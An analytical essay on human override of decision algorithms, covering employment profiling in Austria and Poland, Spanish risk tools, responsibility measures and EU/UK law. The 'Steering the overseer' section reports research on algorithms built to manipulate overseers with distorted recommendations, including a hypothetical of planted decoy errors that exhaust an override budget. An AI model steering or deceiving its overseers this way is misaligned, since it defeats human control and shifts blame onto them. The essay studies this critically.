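Austria's public employment service, the AMS, began developing a tool called AMAS in 2016. The tool would have sorted unemployed people into those with high, medium and low chances of finding work, and most support would have gone to the middle group. Advisers would have kept the final say, for example on who received expensive training. According to the country's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), the service's guidelines require advisers to talk to job seekers about their wishes, career and the causes of their unemployment. Advisers would therefore have had plenty of information that the tool lacked.

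The system spent five years in dispute:

- In August 2020, the data protection authority banned it, a few months before its planned national launch. The authority objected that the tool lacked a legal basis and amounted to prohibited profiling.
- In December 2020, the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the employment service.
- In December 2023, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that ruling and ordered a new review.
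- On 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the employment service again. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* explains that advisers' power to override the tool was central to the decision.

The ruling came too late for the service to use the tool. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the ban forced the service to delete all its data and development work in 2020, at a loss of about €2.5 million. The head of the service, Johannes Kopf, has said that it won't revive the project. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) says that the ruling supports the tool's "continued use", but the tool is not in use.

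The central question in the dispute was whether the tool would strongly influence advisers' decisions. The tool never launched nationally, so there is no national override rate to help answer it. The court could examine what advisers were allowed to do, but not how they would have acted after a year of using the tool.

### Poland and Spain

Poland's experience suggests that the Austrian authority had reason to worry. From 2014, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. The country's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system's legal basis in 2018, and the government abolished it in 2019. The override rate doesn't show whether the profiles were accurate or whether the few changes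 helped anyone.

Since 2009, Catalonia's prisons have used RisCanvi, a tool that estimates whether inmates will reoffend. Staff can change its assessments in either direction, but they change only 3.2% of them. Most of the tool's predictions of reoffending turn out to be wrong, but that doesn't prove staff should have overridden them, because staff couldn't have known in advance which ones were wrong. To judge the overrides, we would need to know what happened to the people whose assessments staff changed.

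Spain's VioGén is the clearest example of a one-way override. Police can raise, but not lower, the score that estimates a woman's risk of further violence, so they can respond to a danger the questionnaire missed. The Éticas Foundation reported in a 2022 audit that police kept the automatic score in about 95% of cases. The interior ministry introduced a new version, VioGén 2, in 2025.

A one-way rule prevents an officer from mistakenly reducing a woman's protection, but it doesn't make the officer notice when she needs more. Police time is also limited, so if officers can't correct a score that is too high, someone else may get less protection.

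Even without a ban on lowering risk levels, American probation officers used 99% of their overrides to raise them. Such a ban would have changed very little, while a cap on upward overrides would have affected nearly all of them.

### What a low override rate can mean

Three imaginary employment offices each handle 1,000 files and override 10 recommendations, all of them wrong.

| Office | Wrong recommendations | Mistakes staff notice | Overrides | Accuracy afterwards |
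|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good algorithm | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Deferential staff | 200 | 10 | 10 | 81% |
| Deterrent rule | 200 | 100 | 10 | 81% |

All three institutions have an override rate of 1%. In the first, staff correct every mistake the algorithm makes. In the second, staff miss most of the mistakes because of automation bias. In the third, staff notice half of the mistakes but let most of those stand, because an override requires a long form and an awkward talk with a supervisor.

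Easier overrides would help the third office a great deal, because its staff already know of 90 mistakes that they haven't corrected. They wouldn't help the second office, where staff need more time, better information or a reason to look harder. Polish clerks seem to have had both problems, since they were short of time and feared trouble with their supervisors.

An office can find out which problem it has by collecting a little more information. It could ask experienced staff to decide a random sample of files without seeing the algorithm's recommendations, then investigate the cases where their decisions differ from the algorithm's. This would help distinguish the first office from the other two, as long as the reviewers are good at recognising mistakes. The office could also let caseworkers record disagreements without overriding the algorithm. Staff in the third office would record about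 100 disagreements, and staff in the second about 10.

A target override rate can't replace these checks. If managers require staff to override at least 5% of decisions, staff in the first office will have to change 40 correct recommendations. Staff in the second office could meet the target by changing 40 files at random, and about 32 of those changes would be new mistakes.

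## When is an overseer's control meaningful, and who is responsible?

The same override rate can result from a good algorithm, inattentive staff or a rule that discourages overrides, so we can't tell whether an overseer is in control by counting overrides. Philosophers have asked instead what must be true of the overseer, or of the organisation around her, before we can call her control meaningful and hold somebody responsible for the result.

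### Four conditions for the overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. An overseer can reliably do that only if some action of hers would prevent the harm (causal power), she knows about the danger and the action (epistemic access), she can choose and carry out that action (self-control), and she wants to (fitting intentions). The first three conditions together make a person morally responsible. All four are matters of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

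A cap on overrides mainly weakens causal power, and it does so abruptly. The caseworker at the employment office has complete power over each file until she uses her fiftieth override, after which she can no longer change a decision herself. Over the year she can correct at most 50 of the 200 wrong recommendations. Whether that is enough depends partly on what else she can do. For a tool that rates university applicants, Sterz and colleagues think it might be enough if the overseer can disregard a rating and report problems to the supplier. A caseworker with no overrides left still has some power if management repairs the faulty records she reports.

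Sterz and colleagues count unattractive options as real options, but not "pseudo-options" such as a stop button that doesn't work. By this standard, an overseer with a limited number of overrides has a real option, although using one leaves fewer for later decisions. If every override needs the consent of a supervisor who always refuses, the overseer has only a pseudo-option, even if the rules set no maximum number of overrides.

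The cap doesn't change what the caseworker knows about a file, but it means she also needs some idea of the files still to come. It doesn't take away her self-control either, although reading 1,000 files to change 50 could become so dull that her attention drifts, as Sterz and colleagues expect of someone who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles all day. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that making the work motivating and satisfying could also make overseers more likely to have the right intentions.

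A cap on overrides cannot give an overseer those intentions. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who overrides a university's admissions tool when it ranks people of colour highly. A cap would limit the damage he does but would not make him a better overseer. The paperwork that comes with a cap can also discourage well-meaning people from correcting mistakes they notice.

### Two conditions for the whole system

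Another philosophical account, which grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons, applies to the whole system of people, software and rules. Its first condition, tracking, is that the system responds to the moral reasons that matter to the relevant people, so that different reasons would lead to different behaviour. Those people can be lawmakers or designers, and they needn't make each decision themselves.

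Suppose a job seeker explains in an interview that a road accident caused a two-year gap in their work history. An office with a budget of fifty overrides acts on this only if the reason is strong enough to justify using one, and once all fifty are used, it doesn't act on it at all. Whether the explanation counts then depends on how many overrides the office has already used on other people, which has nothing to do with the job seeker. Management could reduce this problem by exempting urgent cases from the cap.

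The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the developers know that the model is unreliable for recent immigrants but assume that caseworkers are responsible for the decisions. The caseworkers accept this responsibility but don't know about the problem. Then nobody meets the condition, whether or not the caseworkers' power to override is capped.

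Tracing also helps determine who is responsible once the overrides run out. We blame a drunk driver for a crash he could no longer avoid because he chose to drink when he was sober. If a wrong recommendation harms a job seeker in November and the caseworker has no overrides left, she lacks the causal power to be responsible at that moment. But if she used up her overrides on trivial cases by the end of March, some of the responsibility traces back to her. If she used them well, it traces back to the managers who set the limit of 50 overrides.

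### Measuring the human share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a number for how much a human contributes to a system's decisions. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a yes-or-no decision comes out "yes" with probability p, its entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 0 when we can predict the decision perfectly and 1 when both answers are equally likely. If Y is the recommendation and Z the final decision, the human's responsibility is

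Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z).

This is the share of the uncertainty about the decision that remains once we know the recommendation.

Suppose the caseworker at the employment office makes 25 overrides in each direction. The final list still contains 300 of the 1,000 people, so H(Z) is H(0.3), or 0.881. The overrides remove 8.3% of the 300 people the algorithm recommended for training, which gives an entropy of 0.414, and add 3.6% of the other 700, which gives 0.222. The weighted average is 0.3 × 0.414 + 0.7 × 0.222 = 0.280, and 0.280 / 0.881 is about 32%.

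The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of overrides. In the first three rows, half of the overrides go in each direction.

| Overrides | Share of decisions overridden | Human responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 4% |
| 10 | 1% | 9% |
| 50 | 5% | 32% |
| 500 (half of each group) | 50% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0% |

The measure does not depend on the quality of the caseworker's decisions, so 50 random overrides count as much as 50 correct ones. A caseworker who tossed a coin for each file would score 100%. One who reversed every recommendation would score zero, because anyone who knew the recommendation could predict her decision.

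Douer and Meyer's general formula conditions on all the information the algorithm used, as well as on its recommendation. This isolates what only the human contributed, but it can produce strange results about blame. Suppose a caseworker overrides the algorithm only to withdraw training from every recent immigrant, and the algorithm's data identify them. We could predict all her decisions from the data, so the formula would assign her no responsibility for them.

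Douer and Meyer applied the simpler formula to a weapon system in which an operator and an automated module each have different evidence about whether an object is a target. They assumed a rational operator who knows how good the module is and shares its designers' priorities. When the module was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's responsibility fell below 20%, whether she had to authorise each attack or could only call it off. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". That seems right as a warning about blame, but the operator in this model does nothing wrong, because her low responsibility just reflects sensible reliance on a better source.

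The measure is also an average over all cases, which can hide complete control over a few. Suppose the caseworker makes only four overrides, all among the eight files where a mistake would do the most harm. The algorithm recommends training for four of those eight people and no training for the other four, and she reverses two recommendations of each kind. Her responsibility is 4% over all 1,000 files but 100% over these eight, because knowing the recommendation for one of them doesn't help us predict her decision.

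Douer and Meyer describe an older measure of a person's responsibility for a single event, 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the person's action made a difference. A caseworker with an override left can change the result alone, so N is 0 and her responsibility is 1. If her supervisor would have refused consent, one other thing would have to change, so her responsibility is ½. They consider this measure of limited use to designers, who need an average over future cases. A job seeker harmed by one decision would reasonably care more about that case than about the average.

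A high responsibility score may mean that an overseer has useful information, or that she is pursuing goals of her own. When the module was three times as good as the operator, the operator's responsibility was below 10% if the two had similar priorities, but 40% to 50% if they had very different ones.

### Whose values should prevail?

Tschiatschek and colleagues argue that the power to set long-term goals "should lie solely with" the strategic decision-maker. An overseer who departs from those goals becomes, to some extent, a political decision-maker. They recommend clear limits on what overseers may do and a careful review of the reasons when an overseer often overrides the algorithm. There is an obvious case for this if the goals came from a democratic process, because voters can remove a minister who promised equal training rates for women and men but not a caseworker who undoes the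 policy.

This argument is only as strong as the link between the algorithm and the public's choice. Tschiatschek and colleagues describe their model, in which a strategic decision-maker picks the algorithm, as top-down and technocratic. A parliament may vote to reduce unemployment without ever discussing a cutoff of 0.2, and Sweden's employment service adjusted its thresholds partly to meet volume goals, so a caseworker who departs from such a cutoff isn't overruling the voters. Public policy can also call for discretion. Austria's employment service, for example, instructs advisers in its guidelines to discuss job seekers' wishes and careers with them.

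The political scientist Michael Lipsky's theory of street-level bureaucracy holds that officials such as police officers and caseworkers partly make policy when they interpret it in a particular case. Alkhatib and Bernstein, in *Street-Level Algorithms*, apply the theory to software, which has to make inferences in new situations that neither the policy nor the training data readily fit. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, add that an official can consider unusual circumstances while making a decision, whereas an algorithm is corrected afterwards, too late for the person whose case exposed the problem.

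Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, bases the case for discretion on individual justice, the idea that each case should be assessed on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve this ideal. Better predictions wouldn't remove the objection, because statistical models generalise from earlier cases. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach, in *Proceed with Caution*, raise the related objection that where society is structurally unjust, algorithms alone don't distinguish finely enough which cases are relevantly similar. For example, two people with the same two-year gap in work look alike in the data, even if one turned down several jobs and the other met employers who wouldn't hire anyone of their religion.

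Individual justice, taken literally, is hard to combine with giving reasons. If a road accident excuses a gap in one person's work history, it should excuse the same gap in another's, so the caseworker has to compare people. Her judgement is still valuable because she can notice that the accident matters when nobody has recorded it. Binns also recognises that individual justice has to fit alongside consistency and non-discrimination, and that applying human judgement unevenly can create inequity.

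The caseworker may read all 1,000 files with care, but her budget lets her override the algorithm in only 50. Even if she uses those overrides as well as possible, she will treat equal cases unequally, because her threshold for overriding changes over the year.

The two sides disagree about fewer overrides than it seems. If the caseworker restores a missing job to someone's record, she serves management's own goals. If she excuses a gap caused by an accident, management would probably agree once it heard the reason, and could then change the rule for everybody. But if she gives places to men because she dislikes the policy of equal rates, she is replacing that policy with her own, and Tschiatschek and colleagues' objection fully applies.

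An override that works against a group target may still serve the target's purpose. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that fairness to individuals and fairness between groups reflect the same moral and political concerns. If management wants equal rates because discrimination has made women's records look weaker than they should, it has the same reason to help a man whose record suffered from racial discrimination.

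A practical test for an override is whether the caseworker would write her reason in the file and accept the same decision for everyone in that position. Management might still reject a good reason, and a minister's approval doesn't make an unjust rule just. But stating the objection openly gives others a chance to change the rule, while quiet overrides help at most 50 people.

### Blame without power

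The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. According to Douer and Meyer, this can happen because designers often keep a human in the loop to deal with unexpected events, even when no human could deal with them. The operator then has a duty she cannot fulfil, and may carry the full legal responsibility for a failure she contributed little to.

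A cap on overrides creates a version of this problem. Even a caseworker who never makes a mistake has to leave 150 of the 200 wrong recommendations in place. Yet for almost any one of those 150, an investigator could show that she had an override left, or would have had one if she had left another case alone. Since nobody could have corrected all 200, a fair investigation would have to ask whether she used her overrides sensibly as a whole. A record of the recommendations she disagreed with but didn't override would make this possible.

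Green (2021) would place the responsibility higher up, with the government agency that adopts the algorithm. Before adopting it, the agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. It could go ahead only after democratic review and approval. The employment office, for example, would have to defend the number 50 in public. The process would also strengthen the claim that the algorithm's goals are the public's goals, which would strengthen the case against caseworkers who ignore them.

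Agencies can't rely on overseers to notice that they lack power. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen showed six possible actions each time, and an AI system left six, four, two or one of them selectable. People with a single option felt less responsible for a crash than the others, but they didn't hold the AI's developer any more responsible. Having two, four or six options made no detectable difference.

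Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without reducing people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. They also warn against using a pseudo-choice to preserve that sense of responsibility, which their experiment suggests could work. In the last flight, the drone crashed whatever people chose. When they rated their responsibility soon afterwards, those with several options still felt more responsible than those with one, though they may have been thinking of all ten flights.

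People may judge their contribution better when they can see how well they and the system perform. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) reports experiments in which people felt more responsible when their share of responsibility was larger by the theoretical measure. How much they actually contributed mediated about half of this effect. None of these experiments gave people a limited number of overrides. A caseworker with no overrides left is probably most like the drone overseers who had only one option and were under no illusion that they had a choice.

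### Steering the overseer

An overseer can also have less power than she appears to have because the algorithm's designer has planned for her reactions. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, model an algorithm designed to produce a particular final decision rather than give an honest recommendation. In one example, a loan manager underestimates high chances of repayment by treating the odds as the square root of those reported. If the algorithm reports an applicant's true 80% chance of repaying, or odds of 4 to 1, the manager acts as if the odds were 2 to 1, a chance of only 67%. If it instead reports 94%, or odds of about 16 to 1, the manager acts as if the odds were 4 to 1 and makes the decision the designer wanted.

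The designer can learn how the manager reacts from past decisions, even if all the earlier recommendations were honest. Differences in score between applicants who looked the same to the manager can be enough. Steering fails if the manager would never go as far as the designer wants, whatever the algorithm reports. Xu and Dean assume that the manager has no private information, so their results describe the most that steering could achieve.

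A manager who discovers the exaggeration can correct for it. If the algorithm then exaggerates more and the manager corrects more, the recommendations eventually carry almost no information. When the algorithm's design and the manager's corrections account for each other from the start, the recommendation reveals only a range that contains the true value. If the algorithm's objective differs enough from the manager's, it gives the same recommendation for everybody.

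Xu and Dean's model has no cap on overrides, but a cap could make steering much simpler. Suppose the employment office's software can predict which mistakes the caseworker always catches, and it plants 50 glaring ones among the early files as decoys. She corrects them all and has no overrides left. Every final decision is the one the designers wanted, yet the records show an override rate of 5% and a hit rate of 100%. If 25 of the decoys went in each direction, her share of responsibility for the outcome would be 32% under the simple measure. The general formula would correctly give zero, because the software's data would be enough to predict everything she did.

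Steering can serve a good purpose. Xu and Dean mention a loan manager who is unjustifiably lenient towards applicants of his own race. An adjusted score could lead him to treat applicants equally, and someone who thinks publicly chosen goals should prevail might welcome that. But the adjustment works by misleading the overseer, so it damages the epistemic access that Sterz and colleagues require. It also leaves him accountable for somebody else's choices, which Xu and Dean call "accountability laundering". A bank that doesn't trust its managers' discretion could limit it openly instead.

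### How affected people see it

People subject to these decisions seem to value human involvement, although the evidence is mixed. Yurrita and colleagues studied a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals, based on one the city of Amsterdam had proposed. They interviewed 21 people who let out their homes to tourists, then showed 223 people descriptions of different versions of the system. Participants thought a human working with an algorithm was more able and more benevolent than an algorithm alone. An exploratory analysis suggested they also thought the combination had more integrity. People who rated the decision-maker's ability and integrity higher thought the process was fairer. Neither the type of model (fixed rules or probabilities) nor whether its data were public had a clear effect on perceived integrity.

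Yurrita and colleagues note that two earlier studies found no significant difference in perceived fairness between full automation and a human supervising the algorithm. In one, the human reviewed only cases where the algorithm was unsure. A third found some benefit for simple tasks when a human decided with the algorithm's advice. An overseer with 50 overrides for 1,000 files is closer to a supervisor than to an advised decision-maker, so she may improve perceived fairness less than the newest result suggests.

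The reassurance could also be undeserved, because people who receive a decision usually can't tell how much power the human had. The employment office could truthfully write to all 1,000 job seekers that a caseworker had reviewed their file, including those whose files she opened after she had used up her overrides.

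## Does a limited override satisfy legal demands for human oversight?

A job seeker could ask a court whether a caseworker's review satisfied legal demands for human oversight. Two European laws are relevant, but neither mentions a cap on overrides. The AI Act lists what people overseeing certain systems must be able to do, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a machine makes alone.

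### The AI Act

The Act's oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, in areas such as education, employment, public benefits and policing. The employment office's algorithm would probably fall under Annex III because it helps decide who gets vocational training, but a vending-machine company's stocking algorithm would not.

A provider, the organisation that develops or supplies a system, can't take the system off the high-risk list just by adding a human. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement matters only as evidence that a system does something minor, such as a narrow procedural task, and so qualifies for an exemption. Systems that profile people, as the employment algorithm does, don't qualify. The guidelines aren't binding,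 and the Commission still has to publish separate guidelines on the oversight requirements.

Those requirements are mainly in Article 14. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output and stop the system. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output "in any particular situation".

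That phrase suggests that the power has to exist in every case, not just in 50 out of 1,000. But the whole list applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could argue that a weaker power is enough where little is at stake. This would be a poor defence of an override budget, because a budget doesn't adjust to the stakes. An overseer could use an override on a trivial case in January and have none left for a serious case in November.

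It also matters who imposes the cap. If the software rejects the fifty-first override, the provider has a compliance problem under Article 14. If the software would accept it but management forbids it, the European Commission's *Article 26* applies. It requires organisations that use a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These organisations may arrange their own resources, but only "for the purpose of implementing" the provider's oversight measures, which gives them little basis for restricting those measures.

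None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. A system already in use by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A public employment office already using its algorithm could therefore spend more than three years with a cap that these duties would prohibit.

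### The GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent, but even then the person can usually demand that a human intervene.

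An organisation could try to avoid rules on decisions based "solely" on automated processing by having an employee approve every result. Data protection authorities tried to prevent this in 2018 with guidance that counts human involvement only if it is more than "a token gesture" and comes from somebody who has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. The UK's regulator took the same view of rubber-stamping in 2020.

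The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) first ruled on the scope of Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused the applicant, OQ, a loan after receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ the score but refused to reveal how it had weighted the data. It argued that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions.

As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically or that a loan refusal was significant enough. The difficult question was whether a score could itself be a "decision". The court held that it could if the lender "draws strongly" on it, relying on the German court's finding that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. If the score had not counted as a decision, both companies might have avoided explaining the result, SCHUFA because it had made no decision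 and the bank because it did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

This reasoning fits less well when one organisation both runs the algorithm and makes the decision. A job seeker can ask the employment office to explain the algorithm and the decision, so there is no gap to close. In 2025, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled in favour of the country's employment service, largely because advisers could override the service's algorithm.

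In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. By March 2026, a draft from the EU's member states appeared to have dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

### The UK's test

The UK has rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can also make regulations on which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

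Failing the test has milder consequences in Britain than in the EU. British organisations may make most significant decisions automatically if they inform people, let them comment on and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter rules apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. A British employment office with a cap on overrides would therefore mainly need to ensure that someone could still change a decision after a complaint.

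### Four limited overrides

The table gives the most likely reading for four kinds of limit, assuming that the decisions are significant and the system is high-risk.

| Limit | AI Act, once it applies | GDPR and UK test | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cap, all overrides used | Conflicts with "any particular situation" | Later decisions are solely automated | Fairly clear from the wording, but untested |
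| Supervisor's veto | Acceptable if the supervisor really considers requests | The same | Open to argument |
| One-way override | Conflicts with the power to reverse an output, unless the limit is proportionate | Depends on which direction the person needs | Untested |
| Unlimited right, almost never used | The power exists, but oversight may not be effective | Rubber-stamping fails, but no override rate marks the boundary | Partly settled |

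Once the caseworker has used all her overrides, she no longer has the authority that the guidance requires. Article 22 protects each person separately, so helping 50 people before the summer doesn't satisfy the duty owed to someone refused training in November. The office could solve this by sending later disagreements to a manager whose overrides aren't capped. It would also have to exempt complaints from the cap, because a reviewer with no overrides left can't intervene.

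The cap could also create legal problems for earlier decisions. Even if the caseworker used all 50 overrides to give people training, 650 of the 700 recommended refusals, or 93%, would stand. If she used half of them in each direction, 96% would. Either figure is close to the "almost all cases" that mattered in SCHUFA. A bank can reply that its staff were free to ignore the score, whereas the office's own rules commit it to relying on the algorithm. A court might therefore treat all 1,000 recommendations as automated decisions, though no court seems to have considered a cap.

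Neither law requires one person to hold all the power. Article 14 refers to "natural persons" in the plural, so a caseworker who spots mistakes and a supervisor who can correct them might together provide enough oversight, but not if the supervisor refuses every request for a correction.

The AI Act does require two people to agree in one situation. When a system identifies somebody remotely from their face or another physical trait, two competent people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Because that rule makes it harder to follow the system, it gives little support to an agency that makes it harder to depart from the system by requiring two signatures only for overrides.

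The direction of a one-way override matters more under the GDPR than under the AI Act. A caseworker who can only add people to training could help anyone the algorithm rejects, but one who can only remove people couldn't help any of the 700 rejected job seekers. Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't distinguish between the two directions, so a rule that blocks either one needs a justification.

The AI Act lists tools that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime as high-risk, so it would cover Spain's VioGén if the system meets the Act's definition of AI. Since Article 14 aims to reduce risks to safety and fundamental rights, Spain could defend its ban on lowering women's scores as proportionate. A man facing restrictions because of a score that is too high could reply that he has fundamental rights too. His data protection claim would fall under the EU's separate rules for police,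 which restrict automated decisions in a similar way.

Polish clerks were free to change any profile but almost never did. Their power to override would satisfy one item on the list in Article 14 of the EU AI Act, and the Act sets no minimum override rate. A challenger would have to rely on Article 14's broader requirement that people can oversee the system "effectively", and on the clerks' lack of time, since Article 26 requires that overseers have support as well as authority.

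Under the GDPR, the challenger's case is stronger. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* notes that the court counted SCHUFA's scores as automated decisions even if humans took part in the lending. The "draws strongly" test doesn't distinguish blind acceptance from justified agreement with a good algorithm, and perhaps it shouldn't, because Article 22 gives people rights over automated decisions whether or not the decisions are accurate.

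### Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that the public may be no safer even if an office passes all these tests. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion and seven require "meaningful" human involvement.

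Green finds flaws in all three legal approaches to human oversight. Agencies can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by inserting a nominal reviewer. Requiring that people be able to override the algorithm relies on them to override well, and most of the research suggests that they do so badly. Requiring meaningful oversight usually means that reviewers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and avoid relying on it too much. Reviewers in courts and child welfare already have the power to disagree, explanations can make people trust wrong advice, and training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

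Green argues that such rules create a false sense of security, partly because they let an agency use an overseer as a substitute for fixing the algorithm's problems. In Green's view, an agency that wants frequent overrides because it doubts the algorithm's accuracy should improve the algorithm, and one that wants them because the algorithm ignores something important should add what is missing. If the agency can't do so, it should stop using the algorithm.

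Green cites a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided that they used their own discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

Override budgets have a similar tension. The employment office limits its caseworker to 50 overrides because it trusts the algorithm more than it trusts her, but it cites her oversight when people ask why they should trust the algorithm.

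Oversight also shifts blame for an algorithm's errors to the people overseeing it. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty face match, the software companies blamed the investigators. So did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

### Proving that oversight works

Green's proposal that agencies justify an algorithm in advance would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by police. For other uses, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. An untrustworthy algorithm should have no part in a decision that needs a lot of discretion, while a trustworthy one could largely make a routine decision alone. In the mixed cases, people should decide unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.

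The agency would then test the combination of human and algorithm, first in laboratory experiments with members of the public and then with the staff who would use it. After launch, the agency would continue monitoring, including checking for racial differences in overrides. Green models the democratic review on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must publish a report on any surveillance technology and get the council's approval before using it.

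Such a test could be difficult for an office with few overrides. Suppose the caseworker's hit rate is 60%, so that 30 of her 50 overrides are right in a typical year. Someone with a hit rate of 50%, who adds nothing to accuracy, would do at least that well about one year in ten. The office would need almost 200 overrides, or four years of her work, to have an 80% chance of showing that she beats 50% at the usual 5% significance level. Pooling overrides from several caseworkers would be faster, but it would measure the average caseworker's hit rate rather than hers.

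### Replies to Green

The evidence on overseers is more varied than Green's conclusion suggests. Green acknowledges that call screeners in Allegheny County caught many faulty scores, and in the later vending-machine experiment, workers made good use of overrides even though these were capped. These results weaken the claim that people can't oversee algorithms. Still, nobody could have known in advance which groups would succeed, which strengthens the case for testing.

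Defenders of discretion also object that officials must balance conflicting policy goals in circumstances no rule anticipated. Green accepts this, so the proposal leaves many decisions entirely to people. The dilemma about overrides seems weakest here. An agency can add care duties to its algorithm, but not every fact that might come up in an interview, and giving up the algorithm because of a few unusual cases could make decisions in ordinary cases worse.

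Leaving decisions to people has drawbacks too. Suppose caseworkers alone are right 70% of the time, the algorithm alone 80%, and caseworkers with the power to override it 78%. The combination passes one of Green's tests, because the algorithm improves the caseworkers' decisions, but fails the other, because their overrides make the algorithm's decisions less accurate. Full automation would be most accurate, but the GDPR allows it only under an exception, and returning to unaided caseworkers would add 80 mistakes per 1,000 files. An office might reasonably keep the flawed oversight while trying to improve it, as long as it doesn't present the overseers as a safeguard against errors.

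Oversight can also serve purposes that an accuracy test doesn't measure. A person who contests a refusal wants to be heard by someone who has the power to change it. Earlier public approval of the system doesn't help someone whose file is later found to omit a job. This supports giving a reviewer real authority over individual cases, which counts against a hard cap at least as much as it counts against Green.

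### Which way policy has moved

European policy only partly follows Green. The AI Act names automation bias as a danger, and under the Commission's draft guidelines, providers can't avoid the high-risk rules by using a human reviewer. Public bodies will also have to describe their oversight measures in an assessment of the system's effect on fundamental rights. But a description isn't evidence that the measures work, and the Act doesn't require a vote before an agency adopts a system.

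The amendments of 2026 delayed the oversight duties and loosened a related one. Organisations that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, but the European Parliament and Council explain that they now only have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding. The separate duty to give overseers of high-risk systems the necessary training remains. The UK has moved further from Green's position by allowing more automated decisions and relying on people to complain afterwards. Green objects that many people lack the knowledge or means to ask for a review, and that those who get one may already have suffered the harm.

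Whether a limited override satisfies the law will depend largely on how authorities check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight is effective. An inspector with a checklist could confirm that the Polish clerks had an override button. To find out whether they would use it when they should, the inspector would have to put some wrong profiles among their files and count how many of those the clerks changed.
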